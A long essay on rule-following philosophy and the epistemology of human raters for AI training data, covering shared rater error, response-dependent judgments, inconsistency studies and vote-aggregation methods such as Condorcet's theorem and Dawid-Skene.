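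Martin Kusch sets out the reply that defenders of the community view give in *Normativity and Community*. He quotes the philosopher Donna Summerfield, who pointed out in 1990 that every member of a community can at least be out of step with the others, while a person alone has nobody to be out of step with. Kusch adds that your past self is no substitute for other people, because it can't surprise you with an argument or force you to give in, as relatives can. This is a good reason to ask several raters and let them argue, but it doesn't help when nobody disagrees. If a rater approved the date program and then consulted the others, they would all support the decision.

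Baker and Hacker held that a practice requires regularity but does not require many people, and they described how someone alone could discover a mistake. In their 1984 example, which Kusch also quotes, Robinson Crusoe decorates his walls with a repeated pattern of a dash and three dots. He notices four dots in a row, gets annoyed, rubs one out and compares the nearby marks with his master pattern. Baker and Hacker took this behavior to show both that he is following a rule and what he thinks the rule requires.

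Meredith Williams, who defends the community view, objected in 1991 that nothing distinguishes Crusoe's correction from a change of rule. The four dots may have been the right continuation, and he may have erased one to rebel against the pattern. But the same could be true of a whole village repainting its walls, so the objection gives no reason to favor the village over Crusoe.

In a 1995 example by Grant Gillett, another castaway keeps dried fruit in pots that he has dyed red. One day a change in his brain stops him from seeing red properly, and he concludes that he has eaten all the fruit, although it is still in the pots. Later he bleeds an animal, sees that the blood looks different too, and realizes that something is wrong. Kusch answers that anyone who can reason from the color of blood to a fault in his own eyesight must already have the idea of being correct, and so can't have acquired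 it this way. Kusch may be right about where the idea comes from, but raters already have it, and the example shows how people who have it can find out that they were wrong without anyone there to contradict them.

Blackburn also thinks that fallibility comes from having a use for one's judgments. He imagines someone who sorts private sensations into kinds to predict which will come back. He writes that it would be "ludicrous" for this person to treat whatever seems right as right, because the predictions would soon start to fail. He thinks that calling a judgment mistaken expresses an attitude people take toward their own projects. He doesn't conclude that some extra fact makes a judgment correct, though he sees nothing wrong with speaking of facts here too.

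On both accounts, the raters are wrong about the date program by a standard they already use. They want programs that work, and would use this one to count nights in a hotel or days of sick leave. For Baker and Hacker, the calendar serves the same purpose as Crusoe's master pattern. Either a single rater or the whole pool could make this mistake and discover it.

### Right whether or not anyone agrees

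McDowell (1984), in *Wittgenstein on Following a Rule*, argued that if we accept Wright's view, we lose the idea that things are a certain way "anyway", whether or not anybody looks into the matter and whatever they conclude. Five days separate 27 February from 3 March 2024 even if nobody ever counts them. This requires the meaning of "number of days" to determine already which count would be correct. Wright denied that meaning could determine this independently of what people go on to accept. On his view, a person's count can only be in or out of step with other people's, which McDowell called a "thin surrogate" for right and wrong. Like Blackburn, he added that a community is no better able than one person to tell what is right from what seems right to it.

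McDowell doesn't want to replace Wright's view with a picture in which a rule's meaning settles every application in advance, like a machine that can't break down. He thinks we don't have to choose between this picture and Wittgenstein's paradox once we accept that people can grasp a rule without interpreting it. We can then say that the raters are wrong about the program because it gives the wrong number, and that anyone who understands the request can see this. McDowell sees no need for a deeper theory of what makes 5 correct.

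Boghossian reaches the same verdict. He defends what he calls "robust realism", the view that there are facts about meaning that don't reduce to people's inclinations or depend on anyone's judgment about them. But McDowell still maintains that meaning can exist only within a communal practice. Wright could argue for this because he took correctness to consist in agreement, which takes more than one person. McDowell rejects that account of correctness, and Boghossian finds no other argument for the claim in McDowell's paper.

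Robust realism has its own unsolved problem, which is to explain how the content of a belief can affect what someone does. Neil reaches for his glass partly because he believes there is wine in it. If facts about the content of beliefs don't reduce to physical facts, it is hard to see how they could help cause his arm to move. Boghossian considers this the greatest difficulty for his view and admits that it may be fatal. This is one reason to keep looking for an account that ties correctness to what people would say but still allows that they could all be wrong.

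### Good light, enough time and a calendar

If people call the cow a "horse" only because it is dark, the natural fix is to define the word by what they would say in better conditions. On this ideal-conditions account, "horse" applies to whatever people would call "horse" in good light, with healthy eyes and time to look. A whole village can then be wrong at night, because its members would say something else the next day. The account also correctly implies that the raters are wrong to approve the date program, because they would reject it if they had an hour, a calendar and a computer to run it on.

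Philosophers have proposed several sets of conditions. Fred Dretske suggested the conditions in which a person first learned the word. Others appealed to evolutionary biology and chose the conditions in which the mind works as natural selection shaped it to. Boghossian finds Kripke's objection about larger brains unconvincing. Following Jerry Fodor, he replies that nobody knows everything that would be true if there were ideal gases, yet we know how their volume would vary with pressure. But he adds that some idealizations are illegitimate. If a tortoise were much bigger and faster, it would overtake a hare, but that doesn't mean that tortoises can overtake hares.

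His own objection is that the account can't meet both of its requirements. The conditions must rule out error completely, because otherwise "horse" will still cover some cows. The theory must also describe those conditions without mentioning beliefs or meanings, because otherwise it would assume what it is trying to explain.

Suppose Neil sees a currawong, an Australian bird, in perfect daylight and takes it for a magpie. He may have the wrong idea of what magpies look like, believe that magpies are the only birds in the area, or trust someone who has told him that this bird is a magpie. Better light won't correct any of these errors. To rule out all such errors, the conditions would have to exclude every set of background beliefs that could lead someone to mistake a currawong for a magpie, and there is no end to such sets. The theorist could exclude them together by adding "and no misleading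 beliefs", but that phrase relies on the notion of a belief with a certain content, which the theory is supposed to define in other terms.

An ideal-conditions theory of meaning requires, for every concept, conditions that guarantee a correct judgment. Boghossian also doubts that such conditions exist for properties such as shape. People in the right conditions plausibly can't be mistaken about whether they are in pain, but the shape of an object seems not to depend on anyone's ability to judge it.

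Raters run into the same problem with background beliefs. Suppose they have an hour and a computer, and they use Microsoft Excel to check the date program's count of the days from 28 February to 1 March 1900. The right answer is 1, because 1900 was not a leap year, but Excel treats it as one and gives 2. Raters who trusted Excel would reject a program that answered 1, even though their conditions looked excellent. The developers could specify "a reliable calendar" instead, but that means a calendar that gives the correct dates.

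Reiland's *Rule-Following II* describes a later attempt to specify suitable conditions, published by Jared Warren in 2020. Warren holds that the content of a person's concept of a table depends only on responses that are general and stable. A response is general if it occurs in the overwhelming majority of normal situations, and stable if it survives checking and rechecking. A situation is normal if nothing inside or outside the person interferes with how their mind works.

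Miller and Sultanescu objected in 2022 that Warren hasn't shown how to describe normal situations so that people count as thinking of tables rather than "tabairs". In Kripke's example, a tabair is a table that is not at the base of the Eiffel Tower, or a chair that is. Andrea Guardo asked in the same year why the error-free responses should determine content when the wider set, errors included, is just as real. Answering that they are the correct ones would be circular, because the theory is meant to explain correctness. Rechecking is also a limited test of raters' answers, because a rater who overlooks 29 February when first reading the program may well overlook it again.

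The philosopher Philip Pettit developed a version in 1990 that doesn't depend on a list of favorable conditions. People see a few examples of red things and feel inclined to classify new things in a certain way. When two people classify something differently, or one person disagrees with their own judgment from yesterday, they assume that something interfered with at least one of the judgments and look for a cause, such as colored glasses or poor light. For Pettit, the favorable conditions are those that people would settle on by resolving disagreements this way, and the rule is the one that their inclinations follow in those conditions.

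In a later essay, Pettit presents this account as an imagined history. He argues that people who did not yet follow rules, but who shared certain psychological features with us, would more or less inevitably develop such practices, and that the resulting skill would match our notion of rule-following. The essay is partly a reply to Alexander Miller, who suspects that the story already assumes rule-following.

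On Pettit's account, the raters can be wrong about the date program before anyone has noticed. When the program first ran over a leap day, their verdict would conflict with the calendar, and anyone looking for the cause would trace it to a quick reading with nothing to check against. Competent people do much the same when something goes wrong, but it is less clear that the account avoids Boghossian's objection. People sometimes settle a disagreement by dismissing the side that is right, and the raters might decide that the computer was faulty. Pettit seems to need disagreements to be settled well, which again relies on the idea of being right.

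The developers of an AI model aren't trying to define meaning, so they can freely use words like "reliable". They can justify giving raters a calendar and a computer by pointing out that programs approved under those conditions work more often. But that justification depends on whether the programs work, which the raters don't decide.

### Keeping the community without the vote

The American philosopher Robert Brandom agrees with the community view that standards exist only among people who hold one another to them. But in *Making It Explicit* (1994), he denies that any participant, or even the group as a whole, has the final say. He compares conversation to a game in which each player keeps score of what the others have committed themselves to, including commitments those others haven't noticed.

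Suppose one rater, Ada, says the date program is correct. Ben has run it, and he reports that Ada has approved a program that loses 29 February. Ada wouldn't describe it that way, but Ben holds her to what her claim really involves. She can do the same to him another time, and a third person can do it to both of them. Everyone who keeps score therefore distinguishes between what somebody takes to be correct and what is correct, and this applies to their own score too.

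When every rater approves the program, no one is yet in Ben's position to judge them wrong. Ada can still make sense of the thought "we all approved it, and it doesn't work", because she regularly distinguishes between what other people approve and what works. Anyone who later learns about the lost day, including Ada, can say that all the raters were wrong. Brandom thus explains how a unanimous mistake is possible, but he explains less well what settles who is mistaken, because Ben's score is one more person's view. Brandom counts observation and action as moves in the game, so a failed run can change the score, but only if players take it seriously.

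John Haugeland, another American philosopher, gave the objects a larger role. In *Having Thought* (1998), he wrote that any account of objectivity has a "fatal flaw" if it can't make sense of everyone being consistently wrong. Henry Jackman quotes this passage and explains Haugeland's alternative in *Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution*, a critical essay on the book.

Haugeland uses chess to distinguish two kinds of skill. Mundane skills are the ones a person needs to play at all, such as recognizing a rook and moving it. Constitutive skills are the ones a person uses to tell whether what happens on the board follows the rules. The same distinction applies outside games. Someone sees an animal in the distance and says "deer", then walks up to it and says "cow". These findings conflict only for people who hold that deer don't turn into cows, since otherwise a deer might have become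 a cow. Given that standard, the close-up findings can together show that the distant one was mistaken. People also have to be committed to the standard, because if they dropped it at the first sign of trouble, no finding could ever count against another.

The raters of the date program all used the same mundane skill, reading code. Running the program and counting days on a calendar are different skills. Everyone involved is also committed to the standard that two dates have only one number of days between them, so 4 and 5 can't both be right. The program will go wrong in the same way for 2016 and 2020, and every printed calendar will contradict it. So the raters are wrong, and the program's own behavior shows it. Haugeland's findings count against one another only because a standard connects them, so this is not just another majority, made up of findings instead of people. Five readings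 of the same code, by contrast, add little evidence beyond the first.

Jackman thinks Haugeland goes too far in protecting the standards from being wrong. Haugeland holds that findings can be mistaken, but that changing the standards means playing a different game. That is reasonable for chess, and fairly reasonable for calendars. When Pope Gregory XIII changed the rule for leap years in 1582, he didn't discover that people had been wrong about which years were leap years. Haugeland's view is less reasonable for cats. If we found that everything we call a cat had always been a robot, his view would imply that there had never been any cats. Jackman says we would have discovered that cats are not animals, and that one of our standards had always been false.

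His criticism matters for the runner with the sore knee. Suppose everyone who advises runners believes that more pain means a knee is getting worse, and uses this standard to decide which training plans have failed. If some painful knees turned out to heal faster with running, the advisers would have been wrong about knees, rather than merely having started a new game. An account of shared error therefore has to allow that the standards people use to detect mistakes can also be wrong.

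Haugeland doesn't claim that everything can resist us in this way. Greetings and dance steps are whatever people consistently take them to be. If everyone came to treat a bow as the proper greeting, it would be. The joke about accountants is harder to classify. One person can misjudge how funny it is, and so can five raters reading it on a screen, but it is much less clear what it would mean for everyone to be wrong.

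## For which questions is the raters' judgment itself the standard?

A program can miscount days even if everyone approves it, but a joke can't be funny if no audience would ever laugh at it. How much raters can settle therefore depends on what would make an answer right, and developers ask them several kinds of question:

| Kind of question | Example | What makes an answer right |
|---|---|---|
| Personal preference | Which of these two greetings do you like better? | the rater's own liking |
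| Convention | Is it polite to open this email with a first name? | what people in the relevant community do and expect |
| Response-dependent property | Is this joke funny? | how suitable people would respond in suitable conditions |
| Contested value | Should a chatbot refuse this request? | people disagree about this too |
| Fact | Does this program count the days correctly? | the calendar, whatever anyone thinks |

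Raters have the most authority over their own preferences. A rater who prefers the shorter of two greetings isn't wrong, even if a thousand others prefer the longer one. But developers usually collect ratings to learn what users will like, and a rater who answers that question is predicting other people's preferences.

Conventions also depend on people, though not necessarily on the raters. Five American raters might agree that an email to a new client in Tokyo should open with the client's first name. Japanese business custom is to use the family name, so all five would be wrong. The custom exists only because people in Japan follow it. The raters' agreement is only evidence of what the custom is, and weak evidence if they have never worked there.

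### Funny to whom, and when?

Philosophers call a property response-dependent if having it consists at least partly in how people would respond. Pettit (2005), in *Response-Dependence Theories*, traces the term to the philosopher Mark Johnston, who introduced it in 1989. For jokes, the idea looks like this:

x is funny if and only if suitable people would be amused by x in suitable conditions

This is a biconditional, meaning each side is true whenever the other is. Understanding the word "funny" should be enough to see that it is true, without a survey. *The chameleon's revenge* (2011) gives the general pattern, in which a thing falls under a concept if and only if it would produce response R in subjects S under conditions C.

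We have to describe the suitable conditions without relying on the property being judged. If "suitable" meant "whatever makes people laugh at funny jokes", the formula would be empty. *Wright on rule-following, response-dependence, and self-knowledge* (2004), a set of lecture notes, describes how Crispin Wright used this requirement to distinguish color from shape. We can describe good conditions for seeing that something is red, such as daylight and a clear view, without mentioning redness. To see that something is pear-shaped, a person has to look at it from several sides. This takes time, so the conditions must require that the object keep its shape while the person looks, which presupposes a fact about its shape that doesn't depend on anyone's response.

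The joke about accountants passes this test because we can describe suitable listeners without mentioning funniness. They are awake, speak the language and know roughly what accountants do. The date-counting program fails because good conditions for judging it include a correct calendar. Boghossian rejected ideal conditions as a theory of meaning, but he accepts this kind of account for what is chic or fashionable.

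The word "would" in the biconditional means that a majority can be wrong. Suppose four of five raters prefer joke A to joke B, but they are tired after six hours of reading jokes and have missed the pun in B. If rested people who caught the pun would laugh more at B, then B is funnier and the four raters are mistaken. Raters could also be misled, for example if someone told them that A was by a famous comedian and they were amused mainly by the name. In both cases, the responses of other people, or of the same people on a better day, correct the raters' judgment.

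The biconditional doesn't specify who the suitable people are. When someone requests a joke for a retirement party, they are the guests, because the guests have to laugh. If the guests are accountants and the raters are not, the raters may be a poor guide even if they all agree. Testing the joke on the guests beforehand would ruin it, since they would already know the punchline at the party. *The chameleon's revenge* discusses a general problem of this kind, in which setting up the test conditions changes the thing being tested.

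Philosophers also disagree about which relation to the response matters. Smith (2024), in *On the Metaphysics of Relation-Response Properties*, notes that a word like "awesome" might describe something that produces awe or something that merits it. If "funny" means "deserves amusement", a cruel joke could make every guest laugh and still not be funny. "Suitable people" would then mean people with a good sense of what is worth laughing at, and counting laughs would be an even less reliable way to decide whether a joke is funny.

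Some philosophers have extended such accounts to morality. *Response-Dependence, Rigidification, and Objectivity* (1995) discusses a simple version, on which an act is wrong if certain beings would disapprove of it under certain conditions. We know from the party whose amusement matters, but we have no comparable way to tell whose disapproval does. People who disagree about whether a chatbot should explain how to break into an app will often also disagree about whose disapproval matters. A vote may be a fair way to decide what the chatbot does, but it doesn't show that the losing side was mistaken.

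### One label for several questions

Most rating tasks mix questions of taste, fact and prediction. Suppose four raters prefer an encouraging plan for a runner's sore knee. The plan has a warm tone, says that knees like this usually recover in two weeks, and lets the runner start again on Monday. One rater chooses it for the tone, which is a matter of taste. Two choose it because they believe the two-week claim, which is either true or false. The fourth predicts that the runner will stick to a cheerful plan and have a stronger knee in a few months. The reward model receives four votes for "more helpful", which don't distinguish the raters' good authority on the tone from their very limited authority on the knee.

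Developers have often left the mixture to the raters. *The Empty Signifier Problem* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) quotes researchers at the AI company Anthropic, who wanted a helpful and harmless assistant but mostly "let our crowdworkers interpret these concepts". Kirk and colleagues call this approach descriptive. Raters are invited to apply their own understanding, so the data should record their disagreement. Under a prescriptive approach, developers write detailed guidelines for one understanding and treat departures from it as errors. Either approach can make sense, but it is hard to justify leaving a word undefined and then treating disagreement about it as noise. Kirk and colleagues found both attitudes on a single page of an early paper on training from human preferences, which calls the evaluation of summaries subjective and then discusses averaging away the "noise".

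### Ratings with no preference behind them

Even a question about personal preference has no right answer if the rater has no preference. Ghafouri and colleagues think raters often have none. They draw on decades of survey research, beginning with Philip Converse's 1964 finding that people who answered the same political question twice, months apart, often gave nearly unrelated answers.

Ghafouri and colleagues place ratings on a spectrum. Non-attitudes, at one end, are answers people give to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Constructed preferences, in the middle, carry some information, but people form them on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind, so a change of wording can change the answer. Genuine preferences, at the other end, hold steady over time and predict what people do. The paper also describes measurement artifacts, which are ratings that come from confusion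 or careless reading.

The researchers propose four consistency tests to find out where a rating belongs. A rater can judge the same item twice, the same request in different words, the same two answers in the opposite order, or several items that involve the same value.

Ghafouri and colleagues tried some of these tests on two existing datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbot replies on a 100-point scale and sometimes scored the same exchange again. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated how harmful each of 150 requests to a chatbot was, from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues paired similar items scored by the same person and counted a gap of 15 points or more, roughly one standard deviation of such gaps, as inconsistent. By this measure, 20% of the pairs in PRISM and 36% of those in PluriHarms were inconsistent. The PRISM figure depends heavily on which pairs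 they include, and it rises to 55% in a much larger pool.

In 44 of the PRISM cases, the rater had given different scores to identical exchanges. The researchers classified 25 as non-attitudes, including one person's scores of 10, 50 and 100 for the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" They classified 14 as constructed preferences. For example, one rater gave 87 and then 54 to a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. Such an answer could seem balanced or evasive. Four were artifacts, such as a score of 91 for a reply that only repeated the user's words, and one was judged to be a genuine but unsettled preference. These numbers don't show how common non-attitudes are among all ratings, because the researchers selected only conflicting scores. They also based the classification partly on whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about such an exchange,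 so greetings were likely to be classified as non-attitudes.

PluriHarms compared ratings of requests that were meant to differ only in wording. In three such pairs, 17% of the paired ratings were more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls and 0 to a similar request about manipulating boron levels. Those two ratings are hard to defend as a considered view. But the average ratings for these requests were also 15 points apart, at 80 and 65, so the raters may have noticed a difference that the researcher who matched the pairs missed.

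Ghafouri and colleagues report that leaving out inconsistent raters flips the majority harm label for 18.6% of requests and moves mean ratings by over 13 points. To measure consistency, they sorted the requests into themes, such as child harm or privacy, and compared how much each person's ratings varied within a theme with how much they varied within random sets of that person's ratings. They then repeatedly drew five raters and called a request harmful if most of them scored it above 50.

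Their appendix suggests that removing inconsistent raters has a smaller effect. Using only the more consistent half of the raters flipped 17 of the 150 labels, or about 11%. Using only the less consistent half flipped 11, which may include some of the same labels. The 18.6% appears to come from adding the two counts. The 13 points are the difference between the two halves' average ratings, so dropping one half would move the overall average by only about half as much.

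This measure is also a doubtful way to identify unreliable raters. Li and colleagues deliberately included mild and serious requests on similar subjects. A careful rater who gives 10 to a harmless question about child safety and 95 to a dangerous one will vary a lot within that theme, while someone who gives 90 to anything that mentions children will look consistent. This might help explain why the "consistent" raters saw more harm on average. The repeated greetings are better evidence that some ratings express no preference. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

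### Three psychiatrists and one disclaimer

Choosing better raters won't always produce agreement. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three certified psychiatrists judged 360 chatbot responses to invented messages about mental health problems. Four AI models wrote 90 responses each, and the psychiatrists didn't know which model wrote which. After practicing with the scales for 90 minutes, each psychiatrist scored every response from 1 to 5 on eight factors, including empathy, correctness and severity of potential harm. The researchers then interviewed them about their reasons.

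Agreement was poor on every factor. The researchers measured it with the intraclass correlation, which estimates the share of variation in scores that comes from differences between the responses rather than from the raters or from error. By a common guideline, values below 0.40 are poor. The values here ranged from 0.087 for boundaries and ethical disclaimers to 0.295 for active listening. Scores differed most for responses about hallucinations and suicidal thoughts, and least for those about ADHD.

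A reward model trained on averaged ratings can learn a standard that none of the raters held. On the boundaries factor, one psychiatrist, Rater C, gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 responses. C wanted the chatbot to remind users explicitly that it was an AI and not a professional, and the chatbot rarely did. Another psychiatrist, Rater A, was satisfied if a response didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. A gave a 4 to 170 responses, and C gave 163 of those a 2. The average of 4 and 2 is 3, which on the written scale means a partial disclaimer with slightly over-directive advice. Neither psychiatrist had described the responses that way.

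Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists have different, defensible philosophies of care, and the interviews support this. Rater A put avoiding direct harm first. Rater B worried that a safe but cold response would make someone close the chat and not try again, and also said, "There's no blood test for a good response." Rater C stressed how much depends on a user's culture and circumstances.

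Still, some of the disagreement may have more ordinary causes. The written scale requires a "clear role statement" for a 4, so A seems to have been more generous than the instructions allowed. Intraclass correlations also tend to be low when most responses deserve similar scores, much as kappa is low when one label is rare. And because each psychiatrist scored each response only once, we can't tell how consistently they would have scored the same response again.

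Separate scales don't guarantee separate judgments. The psychiatrists' scores for how bad a harm would be and how likely it was had a correlation of 0.91, which suggests that they judged risk as a whole and recorded that one judgment on both scales. Splitting "helpful" into tone, accuracy and later effect is worth doing, but raters' answers on one may influence their answers on the others.

### Keeping disagreement and correcting mistakes

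If the same 40% of raters lose every one of 100 majority votes, the labels reflect none of their preferences. Averaging preserves some trace of those preferences, but has the drawback seen with A and C. Jafari and colleagues call aggregation a policy choice because it determines which errors a system makes and who suffers from them. For example, strict disclaimers may drive away people who have no other source of help, while weak ones may encourage people to rely on a chatbot too much.

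Several lines of research therefore try to keep disagreement in the data. Jury learning, which Mitchell Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022, aims to include dissenting raters' views in a model instead of averaging them away. Work on pluralistic alignment includes fitting models to individual users, training reward models to predict a range of opinions, and making trade-offs between values visible. Li and colleagues found that fitting safety models to individual raters improved predictions of their harm ratings. Jafari and colleagues suggest asking experts to state their approach before they start rating and storing it with each rating. The developers of a crisis line could then give more weight to experts whose approach suited its callers. Strong disagreement could also trigger human review of a response.

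Knowing who the raters are may help developers only a little in predicting their ratings. In PluriHarms, features of the requests explained about 27% of the variation in ratings, while the raters' backgrounds and psychological traits explained about 2%, or 7% when the analysis included combinations of traits. Li and colleagues point out that the study's design limited how much differences between people could show, and that these traits still improved the predictions. But a few raters from each demographic group would be a crude substitute for asking individuals what they think.

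Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, tried to teach a reward model how divided people would be. They had a language model simulate ten votes on each training pair and turned the result into a margin:

m = |votes for A − 5| / 5

A 5–5 split gives a margin of 0, an 8–2 split gives 0.6, and a unanimous vote gives 1. The larger the margin, the harder the training pushes the two answers' scores apart. The researchers tested this on 150 pairs, for which three people had estimated how ten others would vote. The correlation between the model's predictions and these estimates rose from 0.57 to 0.63 on questions with several good answers, such as the best season of the year, and stayed at 0.80 on questions with a single correct answer, such as the capital of France. The improvement is modest, and it was measured against estimates of people's preferences rather than a real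 vote.

Predicting how raters will split makes sense for matters of taste, such as favorite seasons or jokes. If 80% of an audience would prefer joke A, "80%" is a correct and useful answer. But if 80% of raters prefer a program that omits 29 February, a label of 0.8 records the dissent and still rewards the wrong program. A training margin that grows with agreement could make this worse, because it would reinforce unanimous mistakes most strongly. Fitting a chatbot to each user would be even worse if it meant telling people who overlook leap days that their miscounts were right.

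Some disagreements arise because one side made a mistake, and the votes alone don't show which disagreements these are. One test is whether the two sides would still disagree if they had the same information. A dispute about the date program would end as soon as both sides saw it run. Jafari and colleagues doubt that discussion would have led the psychiatrists to agree, and warn that it might only have produced conformity, but they didn't try it after collecting the ratings.

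Even the dispute over disclaimers is partly factual. Anyone can check whether a response reminds the user that it comes from an AI. Finding out whether such reminders make people in distress leave the chat would take a study of real users. But A and C could know all the facts and still disagree about how many users it is worth losing to keep others from relying on a chatbot too much.

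## When is agreement good evidence that the raters are right?

If five raters agree that the date-counting program is correct, their agreement might be a good reason to believe it, even though it doesn't make the program correct. If five people add up a restaurant bill separately and get the same total, most diners would accept it without adding it up again.

The best-known argument for this kind of trust is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published in 1785. It applies when a group votes between two answers, one of which is right. The theorem assumes that the voters are competent, meaning that each has the same chance, above one half, of being right. It also assumes that they are independent, meaning that whether one voter is right has no bearing on whether another is. Under these conditions, a larger group is more likely to reach the right answer, and its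 chance of doing so approaches certainty as it grows.

If three raters are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384. The majority is therefore right 89.6% of the time. With five such raters, the majority is right 94.2% of the time, and with eleven, about 98.8%.

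Dietrich and Spiekermann point out in *Jury Theorems* that the theorem assumes one answer is objectively right, whatever the voters think. It therefore doesn't support the view that agreement makes an answer correct. If the majority were right by definition, three raters would already be infallible, and adding more couldn't make them more accurate.

### Wrong about the same items

Suppose the raters are still right 80% of the time on average, but some items mislead most of them. On 15% of items, such as programs that mishandle leap years, each rater is right only 20% of the time. On the other 85%, each is right about 90.6% of the time, which keeps the average at 80%. Within each kind of item, the raters still vote independently.

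| Raters | Majority right if fully independent | Ordinary items | Misleading items | All items in the mixed case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 90.6% | 20.0% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 97.5% | 10.4% | 84.4% |
| 7 | 96.7% | 99.8% | 3.3% | 85.3% |
| 11 | 98.8% | over 99.9% | 1.2% | 85.2% |
| 101 | almost 100% | almost 100% | almost 0% | 85.0% |

On the misleading items, Condorcet's theorem works in reverse, so adding raters makes the majority more likely to be wrong. A majority of three is wrong 89.6% of the time, and a majority of eleven is wrong 98.8% of the time. A developer who doubts one of these labels and pays for eight more opinions will probably end up more confident of the wrong answer. Overall accuracy peaks at seven raters, then falls slightly toward 85%, the share of items that aren't misleading. It falls because seven raters already get nearly all the ordinary items right,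 and adding more mostly reduces the number of misleading items that the majority gets right by chance.

Unanimity also becomes weaker evidence. When five fully independent raters all agree, they are wrong about 0.1% of the time, compared with 8.7% in the mixed case.

Raters can make the same mistake without talking to one another. Dietrich and Spiekermann explain that anything that influences several voters at once can make them right or wrong together, even the temperature of the jury room. In their example, an innocent defendant looks exactly like the murderer on security camera footage, and nearly all the jurors will convict, though each may be a good judge of evidence in general. Raters share influences too, since they read the same answers under the same guidelines and time limit.

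The example also shows why it is hard to meet both of Condorcet's conditions at once. Over all trials, jurors may well be right more often than not, but they aren't independent, because misleading evidence misleads them together. Within the trials that have that footage, their votes may be independent, but they are no longer right more often than not. Dietrich and Spiekermann therefore prefer a theorem with a weaker condition, that cases where voters do well are at least as common as cases where they do equally badly. For example, cases where voters are 80% accurate must be at least as common as cases where they are 20% accurate. Larger groups are then still more reliable, but their accuracy levels off below 100%. The raters in the table don't meet this weaker condition, because they are 20% accurate on some items and never 80% accurate on others.

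Copying is a more obvious threat, although a large group can tolerate some of it. In 1989, the statistician Philip Boland and colleagues worked out what happens when voters sometimes follow an opinion leader. If voters are right 80% of the time on their own, a large group's majority vote stays reliable as long as each voter follows the leader less than 37.5% of the time (1 − 1/(2 × 0.8)). Above that, most of a large group will be wrong whenever the leader is.

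### The effective number of raters

Leslie Kish, an American statistician, gave a formula in 1965 for how much correlated answers are worth. He needed it for surveys that interview several people from the same neighborhood. If n raters' errors have an average correlation of c, their effective number is:

n / (1 + (n − 1)c)

The formula comes from the variance of an average. If each score has variance v, the average of n independent scores has variance v/n. A correlation of c between raters raises this to v(1 + (n − 1)c)/n. The effective number is how many independent raters would give an average with that variance. It falls from n when the raters are uncorrelated to one when they are perfectly correlated. As n grows, it approaches a ceiling of 1/c. The raters in the table have a correlation of about 0.4, so eleven of them are equivalent to 2.2 independent raters, and a thousand would be equivalent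 to about 2.5.

The correlation has to be between the raters' errors, because accurate raters' votes will be highly correlated just from giving the right answers. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), which applies the formula to repeated judgments by AI models, therefore calculates the correlation separately for items where the right verdict is yes and items where it is no. Two models that reason before answering seemed to have unusually correlated judgments when the two groups were combined, but the difference disappeared when the groups were separated. So finding the effective number of raters requires knowing the right answers to some of the items.

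The formula can also miss a constant error. If five bathroom scales all read two kilos too high, with unrelated scatter around that reading, their errors have a correlation of zero, and the formula counts them as five independent scales.

### Finding the best raters without an answer key

The votes of more accurate raters should count for more. In 1979, the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for estimating each rater's accuracy without knowing the right answers. They illustrated it with anesthetists who had assessed the same patients' fitness for surgery. The analyst starts with a provisional label for each item, such as the one most raters chose, and works out how often each rater matches these labels. The analyst then recalculates the labels, giving more weight to the raters who matched them more often, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing.

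Three raters are enough to show why this can work. Suppose A, B and C err independently, and each is equally accurate whichever answer is right. If A and B have accuracies p(A) and p(B) and agree on a share a(AB) of items, then:

2a(AB) − 1 = (2p(A) − 1)(2p(B) − 1)

Say A and B agree on 74% of items, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%. Doubling each rate and subtracting 1 gives 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives (2p(A) − 1)² = 0.64, where p(A) is the probability that A is right, so A is right 90% of the time. The same steps give 80% for B and 70% for C. But 0.64 also has a negative square root, and accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% would produce the same agreement rates, so the analyst has to assume that the raters are mostly right.

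The assumption of independent errors causes more trouble. Any two raters from the mixed case above agree on 80.7% of items, so the equation estimates their accuracy at 89%, although they are right only 80% of the time. If a rater who runs every program and is always right replaces one of them, the new rater agrees with each of the others on 80% of items. The equation then estimates the new rater's accuracy at 88%, slightly below the 89% it gives the others.

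The perfect rater loses points on the misleading items, where the other two usually agree with each other. The method looks for a hidden label that explains why raters agree and treats it as the truth. If most raters approve programs that look tidy, "looks tidy" explains their agreement better than "works" does, and no one can detect the mistake from the votes alone.

### The surprisingly popular answer

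Another approach is to ask each rater for an answer and a prediction of how others will answer, then choose the answer that is more popular than the raters predicted. Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed this in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (2017).

One of their questions is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because it is a large and famous city, but the capital is Harrisburg. Suppose people expect 90% to say yes if Philadelphia is the capital, and 60% if it isn't. Those who are unsure will predict something between 60% and 90%. Since Philadelphia isn't the capital, about 60% actually say yes, which is less than the average prediction. "No" loses the vote but is surprisingly popular, so the method chooses it.

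Prelec and colleagues tested the method on 490 items, including state capitals, general knowledge, dermatologists' judgments of skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made about 21% fewer errors than a majority vote. That is impressive for a method that uses no known answers, though most of the majority's errors remained.

The method relies on honest answers and on raters having a reasonable idea of how others would vote in each case. Some raters must also have information that the rest lack. If one rater in five has run the date program and predicts that the others will overlook the missing day, the method can find the right answer from that minority. If nobody has noticed the problem, everyone will correctly predict that nearly everyone approves, and the method will miss the error. A minority with a false theory could also lead to a wrong answer if its members expect most people to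 disagree with them.

### Twenty-seven programs for one job

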